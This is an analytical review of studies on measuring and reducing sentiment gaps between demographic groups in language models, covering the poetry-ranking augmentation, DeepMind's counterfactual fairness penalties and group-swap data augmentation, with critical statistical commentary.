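When the next verse is negative, it always gets a positive rewrite if the input verse contains a demographic mention, and gets one with a probability of one half if the input has no mention. All other pairs stay unchanged. This produces roughly 2,000 rewrites after verses with a mention and 20,500, about ten of every eleven, after verses without one. Together, the rewrites affect 7% of all pairs.

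Sheng and Uthus added the second part after the first failed on its own. They attributed the failure to how few pairs contain a mention. Only a quarter of the pairs with a mention have a negative next verse, so rewriting those verses alone changes about 0.6% of the data.

The long training may have made matters worse. The model trained for 15 million steps of 100 pairs each, so it processed every pair about 4,600 times. With that much repetition, it could have memorised 2,000 unusual pairs without learning anything that carries over to a new prompt.

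Extending the rewriting to other verses was a sensible fix, but it changed what the experiment tests. Most of the rewriting now pushes the system toward more positive verse in general. That push is still stronger after mentions. If every rewrite had turned a negative verse into a positive one, the average sentiment of the correct answers would have risen by 0.50 after a mention and by 0.13 elsewhere.

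Many rewrites fell well short of that. Two raters scored 181 of them from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Average score | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | not fluent at all | very fluent |
| Meaning kept | 2.42 | all meaning lost | as much kept as the change of sentiment allows |
| Gain in positivity | 2.22 | not more positive | a lot more positive |

Sheng and Uthus consider the loss of meaning acceptable because verses are hard to interpret anyway and the system exists to give people ideas. That is reasonable for a poetry tool, but it would be a weak justification for a news corpus. The small gain in positivity is a more serious problem, since the rewriting was meant to make verses positive. For example, "the angel passed away" became "the sweet singer angel passed away", which describes the angel more favorably but still reports a death. The researchers describe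 no step for discarding failed rewrites, so lines like this one presumably went into the training data as correct examples.

The rewriting system may have learned from mislabelled verses. Its training and evaluation sets contained 296,000 verses labelled negative or positive, yet only about 69,000 of the next verses in the table above, which come from the same collection of poems, have either label. Sheng and Uthus do not explain the difference. They may have given neutral verses whichever of the two labels was closer. In that case most of the "negative" verses in the training data weren't negative, which would help to explain why the system's rewrites changed so little.

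### A small rise in the sentiment level

To test the two ranking models, Sheng and Uthus used very short input verses consisting of "The" and the name of a group. They used singular and plural forms for 25 groups of people, defined by gender, race, nationality or religion, which made 50 prompts. For comparison, they used 48 prompts about animals, such as "The dog" and "The lobsters". The classifier scored the top 50 suggestions for each prompt, and two people compared the top ten suggestions from each model side by side.

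| Measure | Groups of people | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment by classifier (−1 to 1) | 0.01 → 0.06 | −0.01 → 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.12 |
| Human comparison of sentiment (3 = no difference) | 3.02 | 3.08 |
| Human comparison of usability (3 = no difference) | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Change in relevance (−4 to 4) | −0.12 | −0.18 |

A rise of 0.05 on the classifier's scale means that two or three of the 50 suggestions for a typical prompt moved up one step, for example from negative to neutral. This rise is a tenth of the change that perfect rewriting would have made to the training data.

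Sheng and Uthus report neither repeated training runs nor significance tests. The published deviations allow a rough check if they describe variation between prompts, as they probably do for reasons given below. Assuming the 50 prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models is about 0.025. The rise for groups of people is about two standard errors, which is borderline, and the rise for animals could easily be due to chance. The extra gain for people over animals is also too small to distinguish from chance. A second training run with a different random start might have changed any of these numbers.

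The human comparison is even weaker evidence of a rise. The average score over 50 prompts was 3.02, where 3 means no change, so the total gain was one point. "The woman", which the raters scored 4.0, accounts for that whole point, and the other 49 prompts averaged no change. The raters also saw slightly more improvement for animals than for people, the reverse of the classifier's result.

The small benefit came with small drawbacks. The raters found the new suggestions slightly less relevant and were slightly less inclined to use them in a poem. They tended to prefer positive suggestions, especially for prompts about people, where sentiment and usability had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for animals. Sheng and Uthus suggest this is because annotators identify more readily with humans.

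I would put more weight on the human comparison than on the classifier here.

The study had already used the classifier to choose which verses to rewrite and to label the rewriting system's training examples, so any verses the classifier wrongly labelled as positive would have counted as successes. The raters had no part in the training, but there were only two of them and they saw a fifth as many suggestions.

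### No demonstrated fall in the sentiment gap

The standard deviation is the study's closest thing to a measure of the gap, and it almost certainly describes how much the average sentiment varies from one group or prompt to the next. Sheng and Uthus say only that it is "across demographic and other groups". It is very unlikely to describe individual verses, because those score −1, 0 or 1, and a deviation of 0.12 would require almost 99% of them to be neutral. Six of the ten baseline suggestions printed for "The woman" are not neutral.

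On that reading, the spread between groups of people went from 0.12 to 0.13, a change too small to show an increase. Only the spread among the animals visibly fell. Even without any bias, if the system drew every prompt's suggestions from the same pool, averages of 50 verses would vary by roughly 0.07.

Sheng and Uthus describe the deviations as comparable and count this in the method's favour. That is reasonable by their own standard, because they did not set out to equalise the groups. But the result is not evidence that the method makes a system treat groups alike. The deviation can also stay the same while the groups' ranking changes, if one group's average rises and another's falls, and the study does not give averages for each group.

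The paper prints ten suggestions from each model for "The woman" and "The man", with the classifier's labels, so readers can calculate a gap for this pair.

| Prompt | Baseline average | Augmented average | Raters' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 (more positive) |
| The man | −0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 (no difference) |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.3 | |

According to the classifier, the gap halved because the man's suggestions became more positive. According to the raters, the woman's suggestions improved and the man's did not, which would widen the gap if the woman was already ahead. Twenty verses per model are too few to settle the matter, but the disagreement about the direction of the change is awkward. The baseline is also more positive about the woman than the man, whereas the opening example attributed the shame and the tears to "The women".

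The lists also contain near-duplicates. The baseline suggestions for "The man" include both "Burns up every atom on his tongue" and "Burns up every atom on him tongue", and the classifier counts both as negative. These pairs probably come from a group swap. To make the collection of verses less gendered, Sheng and Uthus had swapped its male and female pronouns and added the altered verses, and "her" can become either "his" or "him". Three of the ten suggestions repeat another one in this way, so a single negative verse can lower the average twice.

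### Rewriting, filtering or editing the suggestions

Sheng and Uthus offer two possible reasons for the small effect: the quality of the rewrites, and the decision not to rewrite about half of the negative verses. Their own ratings support the first. They could have tested the second by rewriting all the negative verses, but did not report doing so. A third reason may be the fixed stock of verses, because better ranking cannot help if few positive verses in it fit "The Hindu". The test prompts were also two- or three-word fragments, unlike most of the full verses in the training data.

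A simpler remedy would be to delete the negative pairs. Sheng and Uthus preferred rewriting because copyright makes poetry hard to collect, and because a rewritten verse can stay close to the original's content and the poet's style. They also expected the extra variety to make the model more robust. Deletion would have removed a quarter of the pairs with a mention, which is a real loss when there are only 8,000, though just 7% of the whole dataset under the same rule. The argument about content is weaker, given how much meaning the rewrites lost. Without a model trained on filtered data, the study cannot show that rewriting was worth the trouble. (Later work on toxic text compares deletion with rewriting directly.)

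Another option is to leave the ranking model unchanged and rewrite its suggestions. This avoids retraining, but the developer must either store a rewritten copy of every verse or make the user wait while the system rewrites the chosen ones. Training on rewrites requires neither, and the developer can add new verses to the stock at any time. Users also never see damaged lines such as "turnus in this auspicious shore", though these can influence the ranking. However, rewriting the suggestions would let the system offer lines that are not in the stock.

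Neither approach covers every harm. Sheng and Uthus mention a user who writes something hateful about a group and receives a cheerful verse in reply, which could read as approval. A suggestion might also introduce a group after a gloomy line that mentions none, and the augmentation rule would miss this because it checks only the input. For stereotypes, Sheng and Uthus propose rewriting both flattering and unflattering ones as neutral text, then using the originals as wrong answers. That might prevent the stereotypes about dolls and rifles, but it would need a classifier that recognises stereotypes.

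### The public version

Google used the method in Verse by Verse, a public tool that offered suggestions in the styles of 22 American poets, drawn from a stock of 26.9 million verses. *Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse* (Uthus, Voitovich and Mical, 2021) describes the same augmentation rule with a different rewriting model, TextSETTR.

Riley, Constant and colleagues (2020) designed the model, TextSETTR, to work from a handful of examples. It represents a sentence's style as a list of numbers. To make a verse positive, it subtracts the average style of some negative examples from the average style of some positive ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to the verse's style. Uthus and colleagues supplied ten examples of each kind, including "The seas are calm" (positive) and "I am filled with hatred" (negative).

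They chose TextSETTR because it had done better at changing sentiment while keeping the text fluent. In human ratings on Amazon reviews, the setting of TextSETTR that changed more words scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.3 for the older method. The two tied at 2.5 for the change in sentiment, and TextSETTR kept less of the content, at 2.6 against 3.1. TextSETTR scored higher on sentiment when measured by an automatic classifier, at 73.7% against 49.4%. If these results carry over to poetry, the new rewrites are more fluent, but human readers might not find them any more positive.

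The developers also trained the public tool's ranking model differently, with 20 million steps on comments from internet forums followed by 10 million steps on poetry. They rewrote only some of the poetry and none of the comments, so the rewriting could correct anything the model had learned about groups of people from the comments only during the second stage. The developers added a filter that removed obscene verses and potentially offensive combinations of words from the stock of verses. They did not try to keep users from writing sad or angry poems, and the system could still respond to a negative line with a negative verse.

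Uthus and colleagues tested the quality of the poems. The system wrote three lines to follow the first line of a real quatrain, and evaluators took 47% of the results for human work, compared with 82.7% of the real quatrains. The researchers report no comparison of sentiment with and without the augmentation, or between groups, so the public version adds a better-written set of rewrites but no second test of the idea. Google Research's *Semantic Experiences* now describes the tool in the past tense.

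## The DeepMind study: measuring and reducing sentiment gaps in generated text

In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), most of them at DeepMind, measured the sentiment gap between groups in text that language models compose word by word, whereas the poetry study's system only ranked existing verses. They then narrowed the gap by changing the training objective, without rewriting any training text. Unlike the poetry study, theirs aimed to equalise sentiment across groups, whether or not the text became more positive overall.

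### Changing one word in the prompt

In the test, the researchers give a model the start of a sentence, such as "My friend is a baker, and we", and use it to generate the rest. They then change "baker" to "accountant" and repeat. Because nothing else in the prompt differs, a systematic difference in sentiment must come from that word. They generated 1,000 continuations for each job with GPT-2, and those about the baker tended to be more positive.

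The full test covers 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, half male and half female. Each category has ten sentence templates, and the model generates 1,000 continuations for every filled-in template. For occupations alone, that makes 290,000 continuations per model.

The researchers tried a long list of countries and deliberately kept the ten whose names led to the most positive or most negative text, including Syria, Iraq and Libya as well as Denmark, Finland and Iceland. Two countries picked at random would probably show a smaller gap.

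The team trained two models, one with 708 million parameters on news articles and one with 257 million on Wikipedia. GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, had larger sentiment gaps than either in most comparisons.

Three classifiers scored the continuations: a commercial one from Google, a version of BERT, and a count of positive and negative opinion words. The opinion-word count is the least accurate, at 69.6% on a standard test against 92.7% for BERT. But "Syria" and "sheriff" are not on its lists, so the name of a group cannot affect its score. On 100 sentences that people had also rated, the correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for Google's classifier, 0.79 for BERT, and 0.67 for the opinion-word count.

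### The Wasserstein-1 distance

The obvious way to compare two groups is to count how many continuations are positive, but the answer depends on where one draws the line. Suppose a model writes four continuations for each job, with these sentiment scores between 0 and 1:

| Job | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Baker | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

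If "positive" means a score above 0.5, each job has two positive continuations and there is no gap. If it means above 0.45, the baker has three and the accountant has two.

Huang and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging the difference over every possible line. The result is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁(A, B) = ∫₀¹ |P(S_A > τ) − P(S_B > τ)| dτ

Here S_A and S_B are the scores of random continuations about groups A and B, and τ is the threshold. The distance is also the average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If the two lists of scores are equally long, one can calculate it by sorting both, pairing the scores in order and averaging the differences. In the example, the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.15. For GPT-2's actual continuations about accountants and bakers, it was 0.13.

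The distance can be larger than the difference between the two averages, although the two are equal in the example, where the averages are 0.65 and 0.5. If every continuation about group A scores 0.5, while half of those about group B score 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the averages are identical but the distance is 0.4. Comparing averages would therefore miss a model that writes neutral text about one group and a mix of praise and abuse about another. The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is treated worse. It also doesn't reflect the overall level of sentiment, since it is zero whether both groups always score 0.1 or both always score 0.9.

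The study turns these distances into two scores, and for both of them lower means fairer. The individual fairness score compares groups within each template:

I.F. = average of W₁ over all templates and all pairs of groups

With 29 occupations there are 406 pairs, so ten templates give 4,060 distances to average. The group fairness score pools each group's continuations across templates and compares them with the continuations for all groups together:

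G.F. = (1/K) Σ W₁(group, all groups together)

where K is the number of groups and the sum runs over them. Pooling can hide a gap. Suppose text about nurses is happier than average after "Working as a nurse is" and gloomier than average after "My life as a nurse is". Much of the difference cancels in the group score but not in the individual one. For male and female names, the group score is also exactly half the distance between the two, because each makes up half of the pool.

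### Two penalties on the gap

To reduce the sentiment gap, the researchers worked with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a prompt and uses to predict what comes next. If these numbers are similar after "I met a baker" and "I met an accountant", the continuations should be similar too. It would be more direct to generate many continuations for each group during training and penalise the distance between the groups' sentiment scores, but that would be far too slow.

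Training starts in the ordinary way. Once the model predicts text well, the researchers train a small classifier to read sentiment from its hidden states, using sentences that Google's classifier had scored as strongly positive or negative (about 29 million of them for the news model). Then they continue training the language model on texts that contain any of the listed words. Whenever one appears, they swap it for another from the list, compute the hidden states for both versions, and add a penalty:

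loss = prediction loss + λ × distance between the two versions

The number λ sets how much weight equality gets relative to predicting the text. The model still learns to predict only the original text.

The study defines the distance in two ways. The embedding penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, each averaged over the last two layers. The sentiment penalty is the same calculation applied to the features that the small classifier produces from those hidden states.

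The embedding penalty applies to every difference between two words, including sheriffs' connection to the police, so a model can satisfy it by ignoring the word altogether. With λ at 1,000, the model nearly did this. It continued prompts about starting a new job as a sheriff and as a designer with the same phrase, "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". The rest of the two texts was also similar, and neither had much to do with the job.

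The sentiment penalty should still let the model write about policing in one case and fashion in the other, provided that the classifier extracts only sentiment. That condition is hard to meet. If the classifier has learned that police stories tend to be bad news, the penalty will discourage differences in topic as well as tone.

### Smaller gaps at the cost of relevance

Each penalty lowered both fairness scores on both corpora, and a larger λ usually lowered them further. When the generated text was similarly relevant to the prompt, the sentiment penalty left the smaller gap. The effect carried over to test templates that were absent from training, though the countries, jobs and names were ones the model had trained on.

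For two pairs of prompts, the team also had people rate the sentiment of continuations from the news models with and without the sentiment penalty (λ = 100).

| Prompts | Distance without penalty | Distance with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a designer, and you" / "You are an accountant, and you" | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "Libya is" / "Iceland is" | 0.291 | 0.155 |

These figures come from 50 continuations per prompt. With samples that small, two prompts with no real gap would differ by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 by chance, so 0.056 is about as close to equality as this test can show. The result for Libya and Iceland is weaker. About half of the gap remains, and by a rough calculation the reduction is only slightly larger than its standard error.

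The researchers checked relevance by measuring how similar each continuation was in meaning to its prompt, then calculating the share of continuations that scored above a fixed threshold. The table shows this share for the news model with the sentiment penalty.

| Prompts about | No penalty | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 17.9% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| Countries | 33.9% | 33.7% | 29.0% | 23.7% |
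| Names | 14.3% | 14.6% | 13.2% | 9.5% |

The shares are low throughout partly because the threshold is strict. A continuation about getting together with the baker to bake cookies did not meet it. But relevance also fell on a cruder measure, the share of continuations that mention the occupation, which dropped from 9.9% without the penalty to 2.4% at the highest λ. The model that nearly closed the gap between designers and accountants used λ = 100, at which relevant continuations about occupations were 40% rarer than without the penalty. The embedding penalty reduced relevance further, to 5.9% at the same λ.

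Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, barely reflected these changes, so a developer who checked only perplexity would conclude that equalizing sentiment had no downside. Perplexity corresponds roughly to the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. It was 17.9 without the sentiment penalty and between 17.6 and 17.9 with it. It also barely moved on articles that mention one of the occupations. Most words in such an article depend little on the job, so a model can make less use of the job title and still predict the rest almost as well.

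The trade-off arises because part of the difference in sentiment comes from the subject matter. The most distinctive words in the continuations about sheriffs include "police", "county" and "deputies", while those for designers include "fashion", "collection" and "creative". News about sheriffs is often about crime. To give both jobs the same sentiment, a model has to write more positively about crime or write less about it, and the falling share of mentions suggests that it largely dropped the subject.

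If that is right, equalizing sentiment should reduce relevance least for words that carry little information about the topic. The table fits this, with relevance at λ = 100 falling by 40% for occupations, 14% for countries and 8% for names. The Wikipedia model also lost the least relevance for names, at 10%, compared with 40% for countries and 44% for occupations. (The comparison is loose, since the same λ need not close the gap equally in each case.) This is encouraging for reducing demographic bias, because names are the closest thing in the study to a demographic mention. There is also less reason to want sentiment to differ between Jake and Emily than between Syria and Iceland, where equally cheerful news would mislead readers. Huang and colleagues do not settle which words a model should treat alike, and suggest that laws or regulators might.

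Like the group swap, the penalty narrows the sentiment gap between groups but does not aim to raise sentiment. The study reports the size of that gap but not whether the groups' average sentiment rose or fell, so the text about designers may have become more negative.

### Sentiment gaps in 2025 and 2026

Current models still show sentiment gaps between groups. In most recent measurements the gaps are small, and the group that gets the most negative text varies by model.

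It is difficult to decide what to compare the output with. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (October 2025) used human-written sentences as a baseline. They prompted each model with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, taken from the BOLD test set, and compared its continuations with the original sentences. Sentiment in the Wikipedia text already differed between ethnic groups. Sentences about Hispanic and Latino Americans were the most often negative (12.6%), and sentences about Asian Americans were the most often positive (44.3%). Most of the nine models tested were less negative about Hispanic and Latino Americans than Wikipedia was. Models trained on general web text kept or increased the positive share for Asian Americans.

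The baseline is useful because BOLD's prompts for different groups come from articles about different people, so a gap in the output may reflect who those people are. However, a model can match the baseline without treating groups equally. Models trained on medical literature showed no significant shift for men or women, but they would also have shown none if they had reproduced Wikipedia's own difference (4.4% of sentences about men were negative, against 2.9% for women). These models also showed the strongest tendency to make pain medication more probable when a prompt named the patient's ethnicity. All nine models have fewer than 180 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

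In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran BOLD on eleven Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. Continuations about African Americans had slightly more positive sentiment than those about European Americans. But in nine of the eleven models, a toxicity classifier flagged significantly more of the continuations about African Americans, so sentiment alone would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

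The same study found no significant sentiment difference between text about Islam and text about Christianity, but text about atheism scored lower than text about Christianity in ten models. Some of that gap may come from vocabulary, since atheism is hard to define without words like "rejection". In all five cases where the researchers had a model both before and after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests, the gap was wider afterward. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it grew from 0.09 to 0.21. Instruction tuning does not always widen sentiment gaps. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) found that most models wrote more positively about "we" than about "they", but that the difference was often modest, particularly in instruction-tuned models.

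In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence that the level of sentiment and the gap between groups can change independently. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone with a given personality, such as very agreeable or not at all honest, and had each model continue BOLD prompts. They measured the gap as the average difference in mean sentiment between pairs of groups, which is simpler than the Wasserstein distance but misses differences in spread.

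The personalities changed the overall tone considerably, and often made it more positive at both extremes of a trait, but they rarely changed the gap. Only a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, personality and type of group showed a reliable difference, and about seven would do so by chance. Among these, high agreeableness narrowed GPT-4o-mini's racial gap by 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, while high or low settings of other traits widened its religious gap by up to 0.10. Low agreeableness widened Llama's gender gap by 0.28.

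Studies that ask chat models to write about people from different groups give mixed results. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found few notable differences in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Command R+. Claude's texts about baby boomers had the highest sentiment of any age group, while Command R+'s had the lowest. By contrast, *From Minds to Models* (2026) reports that GPT models' responses had an average sentiment of 0.60 in the European condition, 0.27 in the Middle Eastern condition and 0.35 when no group was specified. The gap between the European and Middle Eastern averages is large, but they are the highest and lowest of eight groups, and each comes from only 42 responses.

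Gaps also appear in text with practical consequences. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had models explain unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan, to the people concerned. The explanations were positive on average, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were the most positive. Six differences between social groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they tended to disadvantage groups already associated with worse outcomes. For example, Mistral Large wrote more negatively for younger students when given their age, a difference of 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. A smaller Mistral model wrote more negatively for women applying for credit. Its harsh descriptions of overdrawn accounts could explain part of that gap, since more women than men in the data had one, but most of the gap remained unexplained. None of these studies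 tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Comparing models by these scores is risky. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) adapted the DeepMind test to five instruction-tuned models and scored each by its largest Wasserstein distance between any two groups. They also gave the models a multiple-choice test of stereotypes and had another language model judge their answers to loaded questions. The three methods ranked the models differently. On gender, the judge rated Flan-T5-XL fairest, but it came last on sentiment. Berrayana and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect sentiment score by giving every group the same boilerplate reply, a problem similar to the one with the sheriff and the designer. They checked for this by hand.

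## Swapping the group instead of the sentiment

Unlike the DeepMind penalty, a group swap trains the model to predict the altered sentences too. Lu and colleagues tested the swap on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, comparing how likely it was to name each of several dozen occupations after "He is a" and after "She is a". Swapping every gendered word shrank the average difference in log-probability by 85%. A more careful version shrank it by only 46%. That version left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth did not become a king. Neither version noticeably harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Later, larger experiments showed the same conflict between balancing the data and keeping it true.

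### Adding swapped text while shrinking a model

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, used the swap during distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Their teacher was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the student had half as many layers. Distillation normally minimises the sum of two quantities:

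loss = error in predicting the training text + distance from the teacher's probabilities

The student can pick up bias from either one, so the researchers corrected both. To correct the text, they added a swapped copy of every training sequence that contained a gendered word, which was about 78% of all sequences.

To correct the teacher, they ran it on both versions of a sentence and blended its predictions. The figures below are invented.

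| Next word | After "She works as a" | After "He works as a" | Average of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 6% | 1% | 3.5% | 6% |
| mechanic | 1% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

After either kind of blending, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, the student learns to make both jobs about equally likely for women and men. Taking the larger value gave the most consistent results.

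The test used 10,195 sentence openings about professions, taken from Wikipedia, such as "An animator is an artist who". For each of 18 groups of professions, the researchers counted the completions that contained clearly male words and those that contained clearly female words, then divided the smaller count by the larger. A ratio of 1 means both genders appear equally often.

| Training of the student | Average ratio | Lowest ratio for any profession group | Perplexity |
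|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.49 | 0.24 | 40.9 |
| Blended teacher predictions | 0.57 | 0.31 | 41.1 |
| Swapped text added | 0.75 | 0.50 | 40.9 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 | 41.7 |

Adding swapped text helped much more than blending, probably because the test counts how often the student mentions a man or a woman. The added text changes that directly by giving every "he" near a profession a matching "she". Blending evens out what the student writes after "he" or "she", but the test openings rarely contain either word.

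The training somewhat reduced the quality of the text. When the team trained the full-sized GPT-2 in the same way, human ratings of its text fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. The improvement also did not carry over to another task. When the researchers used the models to guess people's professions from their biographies, the success rates for men and women still differed by about 10 percentage points on average, as before. Deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced the difference to 6.6 points.

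To measure how favourably the model writes about people, which the results above don't show, Gupta and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on race. They swapped names and words such as "Mexican" or "Korean" between four American groups, then scored the student's text for regard. The table shows ordinary distillation on the left of each arrow and distillation with swapped text on the right.

| Group in the prompt | Positive regard | Negative regard | Positive divided by negative |
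|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 37% → 33% | 22% → 22% | 1.65 → 1.49 |
| European American | 35% → 31% | 25% → 25% | 1.36 → 1.21 |
| African American | 33% → 29% | 27% → 27% | 1.22 → 1.08 |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 31% → 29% | 29% → 30% | 1.05 → 0.96 |

The researchers measured bias as the spread of the last column, which fell from 0.26 to 0.23. They describe this result as promising but not substantial, which is still too generous. All four ratios fell by roughly a tenth, so the model wrote less favourably about every group, and the spread shrank without the groups becoming any more alike. The ratio for Asian Americans was 1.6 times the ratio for Hispanic and Latino Americans both before and after the swap. A swap that worked as intended would have lowered the first ratio and raised the second.

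Gupta and colleagues suspect that the swaps themselves are at fault. Gendered words come in pairs, but no particular Korean surname corresponds to "Vazquez", so the program picked a replacement at random. It also replaced first names and surnames separately, which could produce mismatched full names. And it applied lists of American groups to text about other countries, where the categories may not fit.

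### Rewriting a whole pre-training corpus

A model trained to make swaps can avoid some errors that word lists cause. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid 524 people to rewrite short texts so that a chosen person or group had a different gender, race or age. This produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts, 70% of them about gender. The researchers used the pairs to train a "perturber", a 406-million-parameter model that takes a text, a word in it and a target group, then changes the word and everything else that refers to the same person. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", it changed both pronouns correctly, whereas a rule-based program wrote "kiss him friends cheek".

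The team then ran the perturber over the training corpus of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that also fills in missing words. In each passage that named a group, they picked one group word and a new group at random, then replaced the passage with the rewritten version, so the corpus stayed the same size. They trained a model called FairBERTa on the new corpus and compared it with RoBERTa in experiments of two sizes. The table lists RoBERTa's score first and FairBERTa's second.

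| Measure | 16 GB of text | 160 GB of text |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of gender terms treated differently | 36.1% → 19.9% | 40.6% → 35.7% |
| Pairs of race terms treated differently | 27.3% → 23.8% | 28.4% → 27.6% |
| Pairs of age terms treated differently | 42.9% → 38.9% | 36.4% → 41.7% |
| Word-association tests that find a bias | 53.5% → 40.0% | 60.0% → 36.7% |
| Gender stereotype preferred (ideal: 50%) | 52.3% → 51.9% | 55.0% → 51.5% |
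| Race stereotype preferred (ideal: 50%) | 55.0% → 55.0% | 53.9% → 57.6% |
| Age stereotype preferred (ideal: 50%) | 50.6% → 63.2% | 66.7% → 63.2% |

The first three rows show how often the model assigns significantly different probabilities to sentences that differ only in the group term. The last three show how often it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one.

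Ten of the fourteen comparisons favour FairBERTa and three favour RoBERTa. Results for gender improved on every measure that covers gender alone, while those for race and age were mixed. Age is harder to swap because people express it in many ways, including "I was born 25 years ago". The 16 GB experiment is the fairer comparison because the team trained both models itself, whereas the 160 GB experiment used the RoBERTa that other researchers had already released.

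The swaps did not make the model less capable. On six language-understanding tasks, both 16 GB models averaged 83.3, and the larger FairBERTa scored 84.7 against RoBERTa's 84.3. Qian and colleagues also swapped groups in the tasks' training data. Changing the group in a test sentence then altered the model's answer 0.84 percentage points less often on average. That test is somewhat circular, because the same perturber generated the training examples and the test sentences.

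A better rewriting model can still make factual passages false. When the perturber changed the gender in a passage about Queen Victoria, it wrote fluently about King Victor, who had moved to Buckingham Palace with his mother and resisted attempts to marry him off. Another instruction in the dataset was to change "Scots" to African Americans in an account of Robert Bruce's war against Edward II of England. Qian and colleagues accept such inventions for research purposes, and note that one can imagine a past in which the first person on the moon was nonbinary. They advise against using the method for tasks that depend on facts, such as detecting misinformation.

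They also note that the perturber weakens every association with a group, harmless or not. For this comparison, however, the main limitation is that RoBERTa does not write text. The study shows that swapping an entire corpus can change a model's associations, but it doesn't test whether a text generator would then write equally favourably about different groups.

### Balanced data, but not always a less biased model

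Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, combined swaps with the removal of stereotypes and tried the result on newer models. Their corpus had 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia. A language model first flags sentences that may contain a stereotype. A larger one then examines the wording, such as how sweeping the generalisation is, and the pipeline deletes sentences with a high score. For gender, it deleted about 13,000 of the 510,000 sentences that mention men or women.

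For gender, the pipeline next replaced some male words with female ones but not the reverse, because the corpus contained 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones. Görge and colleagues compared a basic version, which swaps words from a list, with a careful one. The careful version skips sentences that look political or historical, usually uses a language model to choose the replacement word, and uses a model to check the grammar and facts of the result.

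| Attribute and version | Sentences changed | Reduction in unequal mentions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, basic | 38% | 44% | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| Age, basic | 34% | 85% | 23% |
| Age, careful | 2% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion, basic | 30% | 47% | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 6% | 7% | 46% |

The last column comes from one person's review of 100 sentences per version. The reviewer counted a decision as correct if the swap made sense or if the program rightly left the sentence alone. On religion, the basic version was wrong on 94 of the 100 sentences. The careful version made fewer mistakes, but mostly because it changed very little, so the imbalance between religions stayed almost the same.

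Gender is easier to swap because English pronouns indicate it even when it is irrelevant. "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he". Writers seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters, and then the rest of the sentence usually depends on it. Gender is the attribute researchers test most, but it may be the only one that is easy to swap, which is a serious limitation for reducing demographic bias.

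To find out whether cleaner data gives a less biased model, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the gender data. They also included a control that many earlier studies lacked, the same model fine-tuned on unedited text. On a test of bias in Reddit-style comments, where 0 is ideal, the 8-billion-parameter Llama went from −4.75 to −1.55 after training on the carefully edited data and to −1.16 after training on unedited data. On a question-answering test of gender bias, the score fell from 0.112 to 0.077 with the carefully edited data and to 0.016 with unedited data. Across the standard tests, the edited data had no consistent advantage, and much of the apparent improvement came from fine-tuning itself.

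A simpler test did show an effect. The models completed sentences about ten stereotypically male jobs and ten stereotypically female ones, 100 times each, and the researchers counted gendered words. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B correspond to the following shares.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Male share of gendered words, "male" jobs | Male share, "female" jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 29% | 50 points |
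| Unedited | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Basic swaps | 36% | 15% | 21 points |
| Careful swaps | 53% | 26% | 27 points |

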